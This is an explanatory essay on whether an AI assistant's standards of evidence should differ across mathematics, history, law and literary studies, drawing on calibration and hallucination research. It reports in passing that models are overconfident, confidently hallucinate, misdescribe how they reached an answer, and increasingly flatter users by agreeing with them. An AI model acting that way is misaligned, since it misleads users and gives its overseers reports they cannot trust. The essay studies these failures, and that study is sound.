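# Should an AI assistant's standards of evidence shift by academic discipline?

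## What an evidence standard is for an AI assistant

An evidence standard is a set of rules for what counts as support for a claim, how much support is enough to assert it, and how a speaker shows that support. Each academic discipline has its own, so a mathematician, a historian, a lawyer and a literary critic expect quite different things when they ask a colleague for evidence. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude don't belong to any one discipline, and people ask them questions from all of these fields.

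Questions from different disciplines call for different kinds of evidence. If a student asks whether a lemma (a small result used to prove a larger one) holds, the evidence is a proof, and even a million confirming examples are not a proof. Someone else asks who killed the princes in the Tower, the deposed English king Edward V and his younger brother, who were last recorded alive in the summer of 1483. The evidence is old testimony and circumstance, so a historian wants to know who wrote each account, when, and in whose interest. Thomas More, for example, described the murder about thirty years later, as a loyal subject of the dynasty that had overthrown the chief suspect, Richard III. An employee asks whether a clause that bars her from working for a competitor is enforceable in Texas. She needs the statutes in force there and the rulings of Texas courts, and a ruling from another state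 may count for little. The last user asks whether the governess in Henry James's 1898 novella "The Turn of the Screw" sees real ghosts. The evidence is the wording of the text and an argument for reading it one way, since the story is fiction and there is no physical evidence to find.

### Three layers

The standards behind these answers differ in the kind of support they require, how much support a speaker needs before asserting something, and how she expresses support and doubt.

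The four questions differ most plainly in the kind of support an answer needs: proof, testimony, legal authority or text. The amount of support needed is a separate matter. Two historians can agree that the case against Richard III is circumstantial and still disagree about whether it is strong enough to write "Richard had them killed" without qualification. A speaker's assertion threshold is the lowest probability of being right at which she should state a claim without qualification. Where it should lie depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with no answer.

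Philosophers call the rules that govern this layer norms of assertion. In the account that *Assertion and Belief* (2026) takes from the philosopher Lackey, a speaker should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. She doesn't have to feel convinced. Someone who has the inspection results for a glass skywalk, and has crossed it safely many times, has the grounds to assert that it is safe even while she steps back and expects the glass to give way. This account is useful for thinking about AI because we can ask whether an assistant had good grounds for an answer without first deciding whether it believes anything.

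Expression covers citations, qualifications and tone. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "suggests", and a booster is one that strengthens it, such as "clearly" or "proves". A field's habits of expression can vary independently of the other two layers. For example, a writer can hedge a well-supported claim out of politeness, or boost a weak one because that is the custom in the field.

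The question is which of these layers, if any, should change when a user moves from one field to another. Someone could hold, for example, that the kind of support must depend on the field while the threshold stays the same.

Two works on AI and conversation lean towards letting standards of evidence vary by discipline. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) takes the stronger position. It holds that even the rules of logical argument are social norms that depend on context and change over time, and that a method's logic is persuasive to the specialists who use it, such as psychologists in psychology and logicians in symbolic logic. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is more moderate. It starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence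 for, and argues that the maxim has some force in every domain of conversation, but that what satisfies it depends on the domain.

The same paper expresses doubt that one standard could fit everything an assistant says. This doubt is more about kinds of utterance than about disciplines. Promises, advice and reports about the world go wrong in different ways, and our four users all want reports. In the paper's scientific examples, standards also vary within a single field. A peer-reviewed article needs citations for most of its claims, a school textbook in the same science can simplify, and scientists talking informally may share untested hunches. Some apparent differences between fields may therefore be differences in occasion and audience.

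### Calibration, with an example

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

An assistant that serves several fields needs to be calibrated within each one. Suppose it answers 50 questions in mathematics and 50 in history, all with 80% confidence, and gets 48 of the mathematics answers and 32 of the history answers right. It is well calibrated overall, because 80 of its 100 answers are right. But its accuracy is 96% in mathematics and only 64% in history, so its stated confidence misleads anyone who asks only about history.

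Real models show a similar pattern, at least between hard and easy questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. The models were overconfident mostly on difficult questions. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, given only sex and current age, they had an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true chance of success was 9.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all the models were underconfident. The study didn't sort questions by academic discipline, so it doesn't directly compare fields such as history and mathematics. But it gives a reason to expect that answers a model states with 80% confidence will be correct less often in fields it finds harder.

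Later models do better, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It scored them by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, while five models scored worse than 0.1875. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated in mathematics. On questions with no discoverable answer, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day, the stronger models lowered their confidence to 25%, even though their guesses were right more often than that.

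Both studies depend on having known correct answers. A court may one day rule on the employee's clause, and a checker can settle the lemma, but nobody can mark an assistant right or wrong for being 80% sure about the ghosts. The question about the princes is unlikely ever to be settled. A developer can therefore measure calibration in parts of some fields but has to assume it elsewhere.

Stated confidence is also just more text, and it can fail to reflect information the model holds internally about how likely its answer is to be accurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from inside the model and steers the stated confidence to match it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

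### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, developers adjust it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, with no labels marking what is true or false. Further training turns it into an assistant. Unless the model has tools, it produces its answers about the lemma and the princes by the same process, without looking anything up.

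A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as if it were known. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They explain that models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model that has seen a particular birthday at most once in training cannot work it out from other birthdays. It can still produce a plausible date because it has learned how birthdays are written. Kalai and colleagues derive from this that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts immediately after pretraining.

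The paper does not spell out what that argument implies for different disciplines. Standard theorems appear in thousands of textbooks, while the contents of a minor charter, or a trial court's ruling on one clause, may appear in the training text only once. An unaided model will therefore probably be weakest on the particulars that historians and lawyers most need.

The remedy for a missing fact is abstention: declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. Models can do this, but their developers have often rewarded them for the opposite. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions:

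| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher, but a user who has to act on the answers would much prefer the other model. OpenAI's own model specification, which sets out how its models should behave, also ranks admitting uncertainty above making a confident error.

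Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question names something familiar, a competing signal switches the circuit off. When the name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant facts, the signal still switches the circuit off, and the model produces a plausible answer without them. A question about a well-known historian's lesser-known article seems to be such a case.

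Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". Much of the disagreement is over what "hallucination" means. An honest "I don't know" is a hallucination if the word covers any departure from the correct answer. If it covers only confident falsehoods, a model can always avoid hallucinating by staying silent, though this makes it less useful.

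Today's models still show a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding hallucination. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall and hallucination across several fields, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best overall score, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

An assistant that searches the web can base its answer on a text and show that text to the user, which helps a great deal with arbitrary facts. It can still choose a bad text. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The story did contain the claim, but the system failed to assess it properly as a source, and assessing sources is most of a historian's work on the princes.

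A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof, written in a formal language such as Lean, only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Once a proof passes, the result no longer depends on the model's reliability, and the user only has to check that the formal statement matches her lemma. No comparable check exists for the questions about the princes or the ghosts. A legal database can confirm that a ruling exists and is still in force, but not how a court would apply it.

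Asking a model how it reached an answer is a poor way to check that answer. Anthropic's researchers observed a model adding 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked for its method, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in school. An assistant must therefore support its answers with something the user can check, such as a proof or a passage from a source, because its account of its own reasoning may be plausible but wrong.

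### How an assistant differs from a specialist

A specialist mostly answers questions within one field, and mostly for people with the same training. When a mathematician writes "clearly", her colleagues understand that the step is routine and they could fill it in. An assistant may give the same sentence to someone who has never read a proof and takes "clearly" as a guarantee. An outsider also can't tell whether a historian's "may well have" is ordinary professional caution or a real warning that the evidence is thin.

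There is good experimental evidence that people outside a field have trouble judging whether a language model's answer is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from language models, mostly on subjects in which the participants had no expertise, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, people went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it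 they were right less often than it was. The models tested are old, but most of these findings are about readers, who change more slowly than models do.

Agreeable models add to the difficulty. Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, a Russian news article on a Stanford study, that the newest models hardly ever make up sources but increasingly tend to agree with the user. Most users, unlike a historian who asks "it was Richard, wasn't it?", cannot notice when the reply leans toward their own view.

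In the same experiments, however, "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence and "I am sure" raised it. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging which answers to trust. This supports using hedges and boosters to show how reliable an answer is, whatever a field's custom. But the experiments used questions with a single right answer. If an assistant says "I am not sure whether the ghosts are real", a reader might reasonably conclude that a better-informed assistant would know, even though many critics hold that James wrote the story so that nobody could.

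## What counts as support in mathematics, history, law and literary studies

Mathematics relies on proof, history on testimony, law on legal authority and literary studies on text. Each field has its own rules about what qualifies as support because each can go wrong in different ways. In mathematics, for example, a conjecture can hold in hundreds of millions of cases and still be false.

### Mathematics

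In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya guessed that if you count up from 1 and stop at any number from 2 on, at least half of the numbers counted will have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 12 (2 × 2 × 3) has three and 10 (2 × 5) has two. The guess holds for every stopping point up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it was false, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample in 1980.

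A proof avoids this problem because it covers every case at once. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even whatever a and b are. A list of examples, however long, leaves infinitely many numbers unchecked, and those may behave differently from the smaller ones. In Pólya's question, for example, the first counterexample is above 900 million.

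Mathematicians use the word "conjecture" for a statement that someone has proposed and nobody has proved. Checked cases count as evidence for a conjecture, and sometimes they point the right way. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it puts all of the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By 2021 David Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed this for roughly the first 12 trillion zeros, and mathematicians still called it a hypothesis. It now has a claimed proof. Pólya's conjecture, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, also had a long run of confirming cases, but it turned out to be false. An assistant could reasonably have called either conjecture likely from the checked cases, but it would have needed a proof to say that either was true.

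A well-known dispute in the 1990s concerned how far a mathematician may go without a proof. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, worried that mathematicians were picking up the habits of theoretical physicists, who could rely on experiments to check their ideas. They argued that proof corrects speculation and makes results reliable in mathematics, as experiment does in physics. They welcomed speculation as long as it was labelled, and wanted anyone without a complete proof to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof".

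Their case rests on examples of what happened when authors left the labels off. In 1973 the mathematicians Dobrushin and Minlos announced a result in quantum field theory that Jaffe was also working on. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe and two colleagues went back to the problem and eventually proved the result in two ways. Dobrushin and Minlos then retracted their announcement. An unproved claim can also deter others from proving it. Mathematicians give credit for a result only once, so someone who supplies the missing proof gets little credit for "filling in the details of a theorem by X" but a great deal for "verifying a conjecture of X".

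Jaffe and Quinn used William Thurston, a Fields medallist, as one of their cautionary examples. He had claimed a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces, and they complained that the proof "was never fully published" and that the claim had become a roadblock for others. Thurston (1994) replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that he did have a proof, a complete and detailed flow of ideas that had survived a great deal of scrutiny by himself and others, but he lacked an audience with the background to absorb it. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true.

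Thurston's larger point was that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. He thought the reliability of mathematics comes mainly from people who know a subject and think critically about its ideas, few of whom check arguments line by line. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, experts came to believe from its high-level ideas that it was basically correct, long before anyone could check the details. Thurston said he wasn't asking for weaker standards of proof.

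In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that Thurston had avoided what they saw as the key issues, "truth in advertising" and a proof in the written record. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without this context, as a general meditation on proof, when he was also defending his own work.

The two sides disagree less than it seems about what a proof has to achieve, and neither would have accepted Pólya's 900 million cases. They disagree about whether the proof has to be on paper or can exist in the shared knowledge of a community that can produce the details when asked. Thurston's account may well be the better description of how specialists work. It is less useful to the student with the lemma, who doesn't belong to that community and can't tell whether an assistant could really fill a gap,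 so the written proof and the honest label matter more to her.

Thurston wrote that formal proofs were, for the time being, "out of reach and mostly irrelevant", though he expected computers to change that, and they have. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean, the proof language mentioned earlier, as the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. Taylor, a mathematician, uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of mathematics that has already been checked. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

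Nobody could have refereed that in the usual way. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had made four checks:

1. The formal statement is the one mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis". It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
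2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement, and not one that merely resembles it. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code.
4. The proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it too.

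Computers did most of this work, but only people can do the first check, because it requires knowing what the mathematician meant. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 equals 0. If a student carelessly translates "a − b is never negative" using these numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof of the formal statement, even though the claim she meant is false when a is 2 and b is 3.

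A version of this happened on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discussed them in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post that set out the four checks. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, so a reader who saw "includes Lean code" and took the conjecture as proved would have made the mistake herself.

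Mathematicians have started to treat formal verification as the normal test for AI-written proofs. An OpenAI model recently refuted a famous conjecture about four-dimensional spheres by two routes, only one of which has a Lean proof. The other route builds on work that Morrison helped to develop, and Morrison (2026) jokes about it in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that "maybe it is nonsense! That's how late 2026 mathematics works, isn't it?"

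A proof checked by the software Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration on this point, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and teach. In their view, mass-produced verdicts of "true" and "false" break the link between solving a problem and gaining insight. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that ideas of understanding and of valid proof have always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments thousands of pages long that no single person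 can absorb.

This dispute is about what mathematics is for, and both sides can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The dispute still bears on the student's question, because showing that the lemma holds and explaining why it holds require different support. A Lean file is the best possible way to show that it holds, but explaining why requires an argument she can follow.

### History

A historian can't give a mathematical proof, like Alpöge's, that Richard III had the princes killed, and can't repeat the events of 1483 to check. She works from documents and a few objects, and her main method is source criticism, which means judging how far to believe each source and on which matters.

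Historians usually begin by dividing sources into primary ones, which come from the time or from people involved, and secondary ones, which later writers put together from other sources. The same source can be either, depending on the question. Thomas More was a small child in 1483, so he is a late, second-hand source on the murder of the Princes in the Tower, but he is a very good primary source on what people around the Tudor court believed in the 1510s.

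Historians next consider a document's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether it is what it appears to be. The most useful early account of the princes is by Dominic Mancini, an Italian cleric who was in London until July 1483. Historians knew nothing of it until a scholar came across the manuscript in a library in Lille in the 1930s. They also consider when a source was written. Mancini finished writing in December 1483, only months after the events, while More wrote three decades later.

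Historians also ask what an author could have known and what he stood to gain. By these tests, Mancini's account is in some ways stronger evidence than More's, though it is vaguer. Mancini probably spoke little English and depended on informants, one of whom seems to have been the older boy's doctor. But he was writing for a French archbishop, before there was a Tudor king to please. He reports that the boys were seen less and less often at the windows of the Tower and then not at all, and that people already suspected the elder was dead, but he says he could not find out whether this was true or how the boy had died. More names the killers and has Sir James Tyrell confess to arranging the murder, but no copy of the confession survives. More had also grown up partly in the household of John Morton, one of Richard's bitterest enemies.

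Corroboration helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose a report is four times as likely to reach us if an event happened as if it didn't. One such report multiplies the odds that the event happened by 4, and two independent ones multiply them by 16. If the second writer copied the first, or if they picked up the same court gossip, the factor is still about 4. Several Tudor accounts blame Richard, and much of the argument is over how many independent sources they represent.

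Historians put new evidence through the same steps. In an article published online in 2020, the historian Tim Thornton showed that two sons of Miles Forest, one of the killers More names, were in royal service while More was writing. This makes it more plausible that More had inside information, but it doesn't confirm what he was told. In 2023 the writer Philippa Langley, who believes that the princes survived, publicised a receipt of 1487 for weapons meant for a son of Edward IV. Even if the receipt is genuine, it shows only what the people paying for the weapons claimed, and they were backing a pretender to the English throne whose claim depended on royal parentage.

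Silence in the record can also be evidence that an event did not happen, under conditions that the French historians Langlois and Seignobos set out in 1898. Roughly, the author must have been in a position to know about the event, and must have been the kind of author who would certainly have recorded it. These conditions matter because silence is weaker evidence when the author was less likely to mention the event. If an author would have mentioned it nine times out of ten, silence cuts the odds that it happened by 90%, but if the author would have mentioned it only one time in ten, silence cuts them by just 10%.

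Richard's own silence meets the conditions fairly well. By the autumn of 1483 rumours of the boys' deaths were helping his enemies raise a rebellion, and he could have ended the rumours by showing the boys in public, but he never did. Henry VII, who took the throne from him, faced a similar problem in 1487, when a boy was posing as the Earl of Warwick, and Henry had the real earl brought out of the Tower and shown to Londoners. But silence also counts on the other side. When Henry's first parliament condemned Richard in 1485, it accused him of "shedding of infants' blood" without naming the princes, which is odd if the new government knew what had happened to them.

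An assistant that searches an archive and finds nothing has only weak evidence that a record doesn't exist. It can read only what someone has digitised, and the relevant page may not have been. Before it treats the empty result as evidence, it needs a reason to think that the record would be there and that the search would have found it.

### Law

Suppose the employee in Texas finds an excellent opinion by a California judge on why clauses like hers harm workers. Even if everything in it is right, it will do her little good, because the two states' laws differ. California law makes nearly all such clauses void, while the Texas statute makes a clause enforceable if it belongs to an otherwise valid agreement and its limits on time, area and type of work are reasonable. If the limits are too broad, the court is supposed to narrow them, so a clause is often enforceable in part.

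Support in law rests on authority. A trial judge in Houston has to follow the Texas Supreme Court even when she is convinced it is wrong. A mathematician has no comparable duty to defer to a Fields medallist. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that he and his colleagues were "infallible only because we are final". A ruling can therefore strongly support a claim about what the law is while giving little reason to think the law is just or sensible.

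Lawyers call an earlier ruling a precedent. It is binding if the court deciding the new case must follow it, and persuasive if that court may consider it but is free to disagree. This depends mainly on jurisdiction, the territory and subjects over which a court has power. A California court's opinion is at most persuasive in Texas. Even when a ruling is binding, later courts must follow only the reasoning that the decision depended on. A judge's passing remarks on other matters are merely persuasive, so a sentence quoted accurately from a Texas Supreme Court opinion may not be Texas law.

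A ruling must also still be good law, meaning that no later court or legislature has undone it. This is easy to miss when answering the employee's question. In 1994 the Texas Supreme Court reasoned, in *Light v. Centel Cellular*, that an employer's promise couldn't support such a clause if the employer could escape the promise by firing the worker. Most American employers can fire people at any time, so this reasoning mattered a great deal. In 2006, in *Alex Sheshunoff Management Services v. Johnson*, the court changed its position and held that the clause becomes enforceable once the employer keeps its promise, for example by giving the worker confidential information. Someone who read only the 1994 case could quote it accurately and would still give the employee false hope.

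Regulations can change even faster. In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have banned most noncompete clauses nationwide. A federal judge in Dallas struck it down in August, before it took effect, and the commission later dropped its appeal. Thousands of articles from that spring must have told workers that their clauses were about to become void. A language model that learned from those articles and didn't check what happened to the rule would have many sources for a claim that turned out to be wrong.

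Courtroom standards of proof are separate from legal authority, which settles what the law is. They set how sure a judge or jury must be about what happened, such as whether the employer gave the employee confidential information. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. In criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Some American cases use a standard in between, "clear and convincing evidence".

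The gap between the civil and criminal standards reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting a claim is k times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the two risks balance when the probability of the claim is k/(k + 1). In a civil case, an error against either party is about equally bad, so k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read that as k = 10, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it follows the same logic as an assertion threshold.

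Legal proof takes more than probability, as the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen showed in 1977 with an imaginary rodeo. Of the 1,000 spectators, only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of a ticket. It is more likely than not (50.1%) that he didn't pay, yet almost everyone thinks the organisers should lose, because they have no evidence about him in particular. Lawyers and philosophers still argue over why. The case is a little like Pólya's conjecture, in that numbers can raise the probability of a claim and still be the wrong kind of support for it.

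Courts also refuse to hear some evidence that a historian would use. More's story of Tyrell's confession is a report of what someone else said, and the rules against hearsay would usually keep it from a jury. A historian would read it but give it less weight. A criminal conviction also requires stronger proof than a historian's conclusion does. In 1984 a British television company staged a trial of Richard III, with real barristers and expert witnesses, and the jury found him not guilty. Many historians think he was probably responsible, which is consistent with that verdict.

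### Literary studies

Some claims about "The Turn of the Screw" are true or false. In one scene the governess points across a lake at the ghost of Miss Jessel, her dead predecessor, and the housekeeper, Mrs Grose, asks "Where on earth do you see anything?" A critic who wrote that Mrs Grose sees the ghost there would be wrong, and anyone with a copy of the book could quickly show it.

Interpretation begins when a critic argues from such details to a reading of the whole. Edmund Wilson argued in 1934 that the ghosts are the governess's hallucinations. The scene at the lake fits this reading well, but an earlier scene doesn't. In it, the governess describes to Mrs Grose a strange man she has seen, with "red hair, very red, close-curling", and Mrs Grose recognises him as Peter Quint, a servant who has died. The governess has apparently never heard of Quint, so it is hard to see how she could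 hallucinate an accurate likeness of him.

In 1957 another critic, John Silver, found a possible answer in the same conversation. Mrs Grose asks whether the man was someone from the village, and the governess replies that he wasn't: "I didn't tell you, but I made sure." To make sure, she must have asked somebody, who could have told her what Quint looked like. Silver's point removes the strongest objection to the reading that she imagined the ghosts, though it doesn't prove that reading. His evidence was a few words in the text that had been available to every earlier reader.

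This exchange shows much of what critics mean when they call one reading better supported than another. A good reading explains the details that seem to count against it, as well as the ones its author picked out, and it fits the surrounding text. For example, near the end of the story the boy Miles cries "Peter Quint—you devil!" Quoted alone, this sounds as if he sees Quint and is cursing him. But the governess has just pressed him to say whom he means, and straight afterwards he looks round the room and asks "Where?" He may be naming the man he thinks she sees, and "devil" may refer to the governess.

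Context also includes the history of the language and of the text. When the 17th-century poet Andrew Marvell writes of "my vegetable love", a modern reader may think of cabbages, but in Marvell's time "vegetable" could describe anything that lived and grew as plants do. A historical dictionary is enough to refute a reading that depends on the modern meaning. Henry James revised *The Turn of the Screw* for an edition of 1908, so a critic whose argument depends on one word needs to know which version it comes from. Notebooks and letters help too. James recorded in 1895 that the Archbishop of Canterbury had told him the anecdote behind the story, and in the anecdote the ghosts are real. This is good evidence of where he started, but schools of criticism differ on how much it counts towards the meaning of the finished story.

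Jonathan Kramnick, a literary scholar at Yale, defends this kind of knowledge in *Criticism and Truth* (2023). He treats close reading as a craft that critics practise in writing, above all when they work an author's words into their own sentences. A clumsy critic distorts the quoted words to fit the argument, and other trained readers can tell. On this view, skilled people can judge whether a reading is apt or inept, even though there is no procedure like Lean's for checking it.

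Thurston described mathematicians in similar terms, as a community whose members are good at sensing where an argument is weak. But a mathematician under challenge can keep supplying details until nothing is left to dispute, whereas two good readers may still weigh a text differently after a critic has quoted more of it. On Kramnick's account, an outsider without the training also has to take the experts' sense of aptness on trust. An assistant can partly make up for this by quoting both the passage its reading depends on and the passage that is hardest to reconcile with it.

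### How the checks compare

The time a check takes also varies widely within each field. Thurston observed that a specialist can often explain a new proof to a close colleague in minutes, while the same colleague needs hours or days to read the written paper. When a proof leaves a lot out, checking it can take years. Grigori Perelman's 2002–2003 proof of the original Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spaces, filled fewer than 70 pages, and one effort to spell it out filled a book of more than 500. In 2026 mathematicians working with AI agents translated most of the argument into Lean within half a month, according to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026). Nothing has sped up historians' weighing of Mancini against More to the same degree. The times below for history, law and literary studies are rough estimates.

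| Claim | Kind of support | Who can check it | How long a check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem, with a written proof | An argument that covers every case | Specialists in the subfield | Hours or days for a short paper, years for a very long or sketchy one |
| A theorem, with a Lean proof | A formal proof, plus a formal statement that means what people intend | Anyone with a computer for the proof, mathematicians for the statement | About a day for the Riemann hypothesis |
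| A past event | Sources weighed for origin, date, interest and independence | Anyone for a quotation, historians of the period for its weight | Minutes for a digitised quotation, months or years for the weighing |
| What the law is | Statutes and binding rulings that are still in force | Anyone with a legal database for their status, a lawyer for how they apply | Minutes for their status, hours or days for how they apply, months or years for a court's ruling |
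| What happened, in a court case | Admissible evidence that meets the standard of proof | A judge or jury | Days or weeks of trial, after months of preparation |
| What a literary work means | Quoted words, read in context | Any reader for the quotation, trained critics for the reading | Minutes for the quotation, an evening to reread the novella, and no fixed end to the argument |

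## One standard or many: the arguments

Scholars who study proofs, chronicles, statutes and novellas might judge these different materials by one standard of evidence, or their standards might differ too. In the first case, they would be like two doctors, one listening to a patient's chest and the other reading a scan, who both want good reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia. Which case holds affects what an assistant should do when people in two fields disagree about the same claim.

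### The case for variation

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin made the best-known case for variation in his 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. Logicians of his time mostly judged arguments by their form, but he thought a courtroom was a better model. He asked what other people can demand from someone who makes a claim, and found the same parts in every sort of argument. In his standard example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject. Harry's birthplace is the data. The warrant is the general rule that leads from the data to the claim, in this case that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The nationality statutes are the backing for that rule, and "presumably" is a qualifier. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

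Toulmin's point about fields mainly concerns the backing. He compared three rules that look alike: a whale will be a mammal, a Bermudan will be a Briton, and a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. Zoological classification backs the first rule, statutes back the second, and statistics back the third. A survey could support the rule about Saudi Arabians but couldn't show that whales are mammals. Toulmin called the parts of an argument "field-invariant" because they stay the same across fields, and he called the criteria for judging what goes into them "field-dependent".

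The employee's question about her noncompete clause fits this layout well. The data are the terms of the clause, for example a limit of one year within the city of Houston. The warrant is that Texas courts enforce reasonable limits in a clause that is part of a valid agreement, and the backing is the statute and the rulings. The rebuttal is that her employer never gave her the confidential information it had promised. The question about the princes has the same parts with different contents. When a historian argues from Thomas More's account to Richard's guilt, her warrant is a rule about how far to trust a well-connected writer thirty years after the event, and her backing is what she knows about how reliable such writers have proved elsewhere.

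Toulmin also separated the force of a word like "probably" from the criteria for using it. The criteria differ between law and history, but the word has the same force in both, committing the speaker to a claim with a reservation. A user who reads "probably" in an assistant's legal answer and again in a historical one should be able to rely on it equally. Even the classic argument for variation therefore does not support letting calibration vary.

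The usual objection to Toulmin's view is that it leads to relativism, on which no standard is better than another except by the standards of some group. If people in each field judge their own arguments, astrologers seem entitled to judge astrology. Godden argues for this reason that theories of how to evaluate arguments are better off without fields. Bermejo-Luque, in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, replies that relativism doesn't follow from the model. Toulmin's later lecture, *Reasoning in Theory and Practice*, supports this reply. In it, he held that the most reflective and best-informed people in each area refine its standards, and that later generations will move beyond ours. If standards can improve, people can criticise the ones they have.

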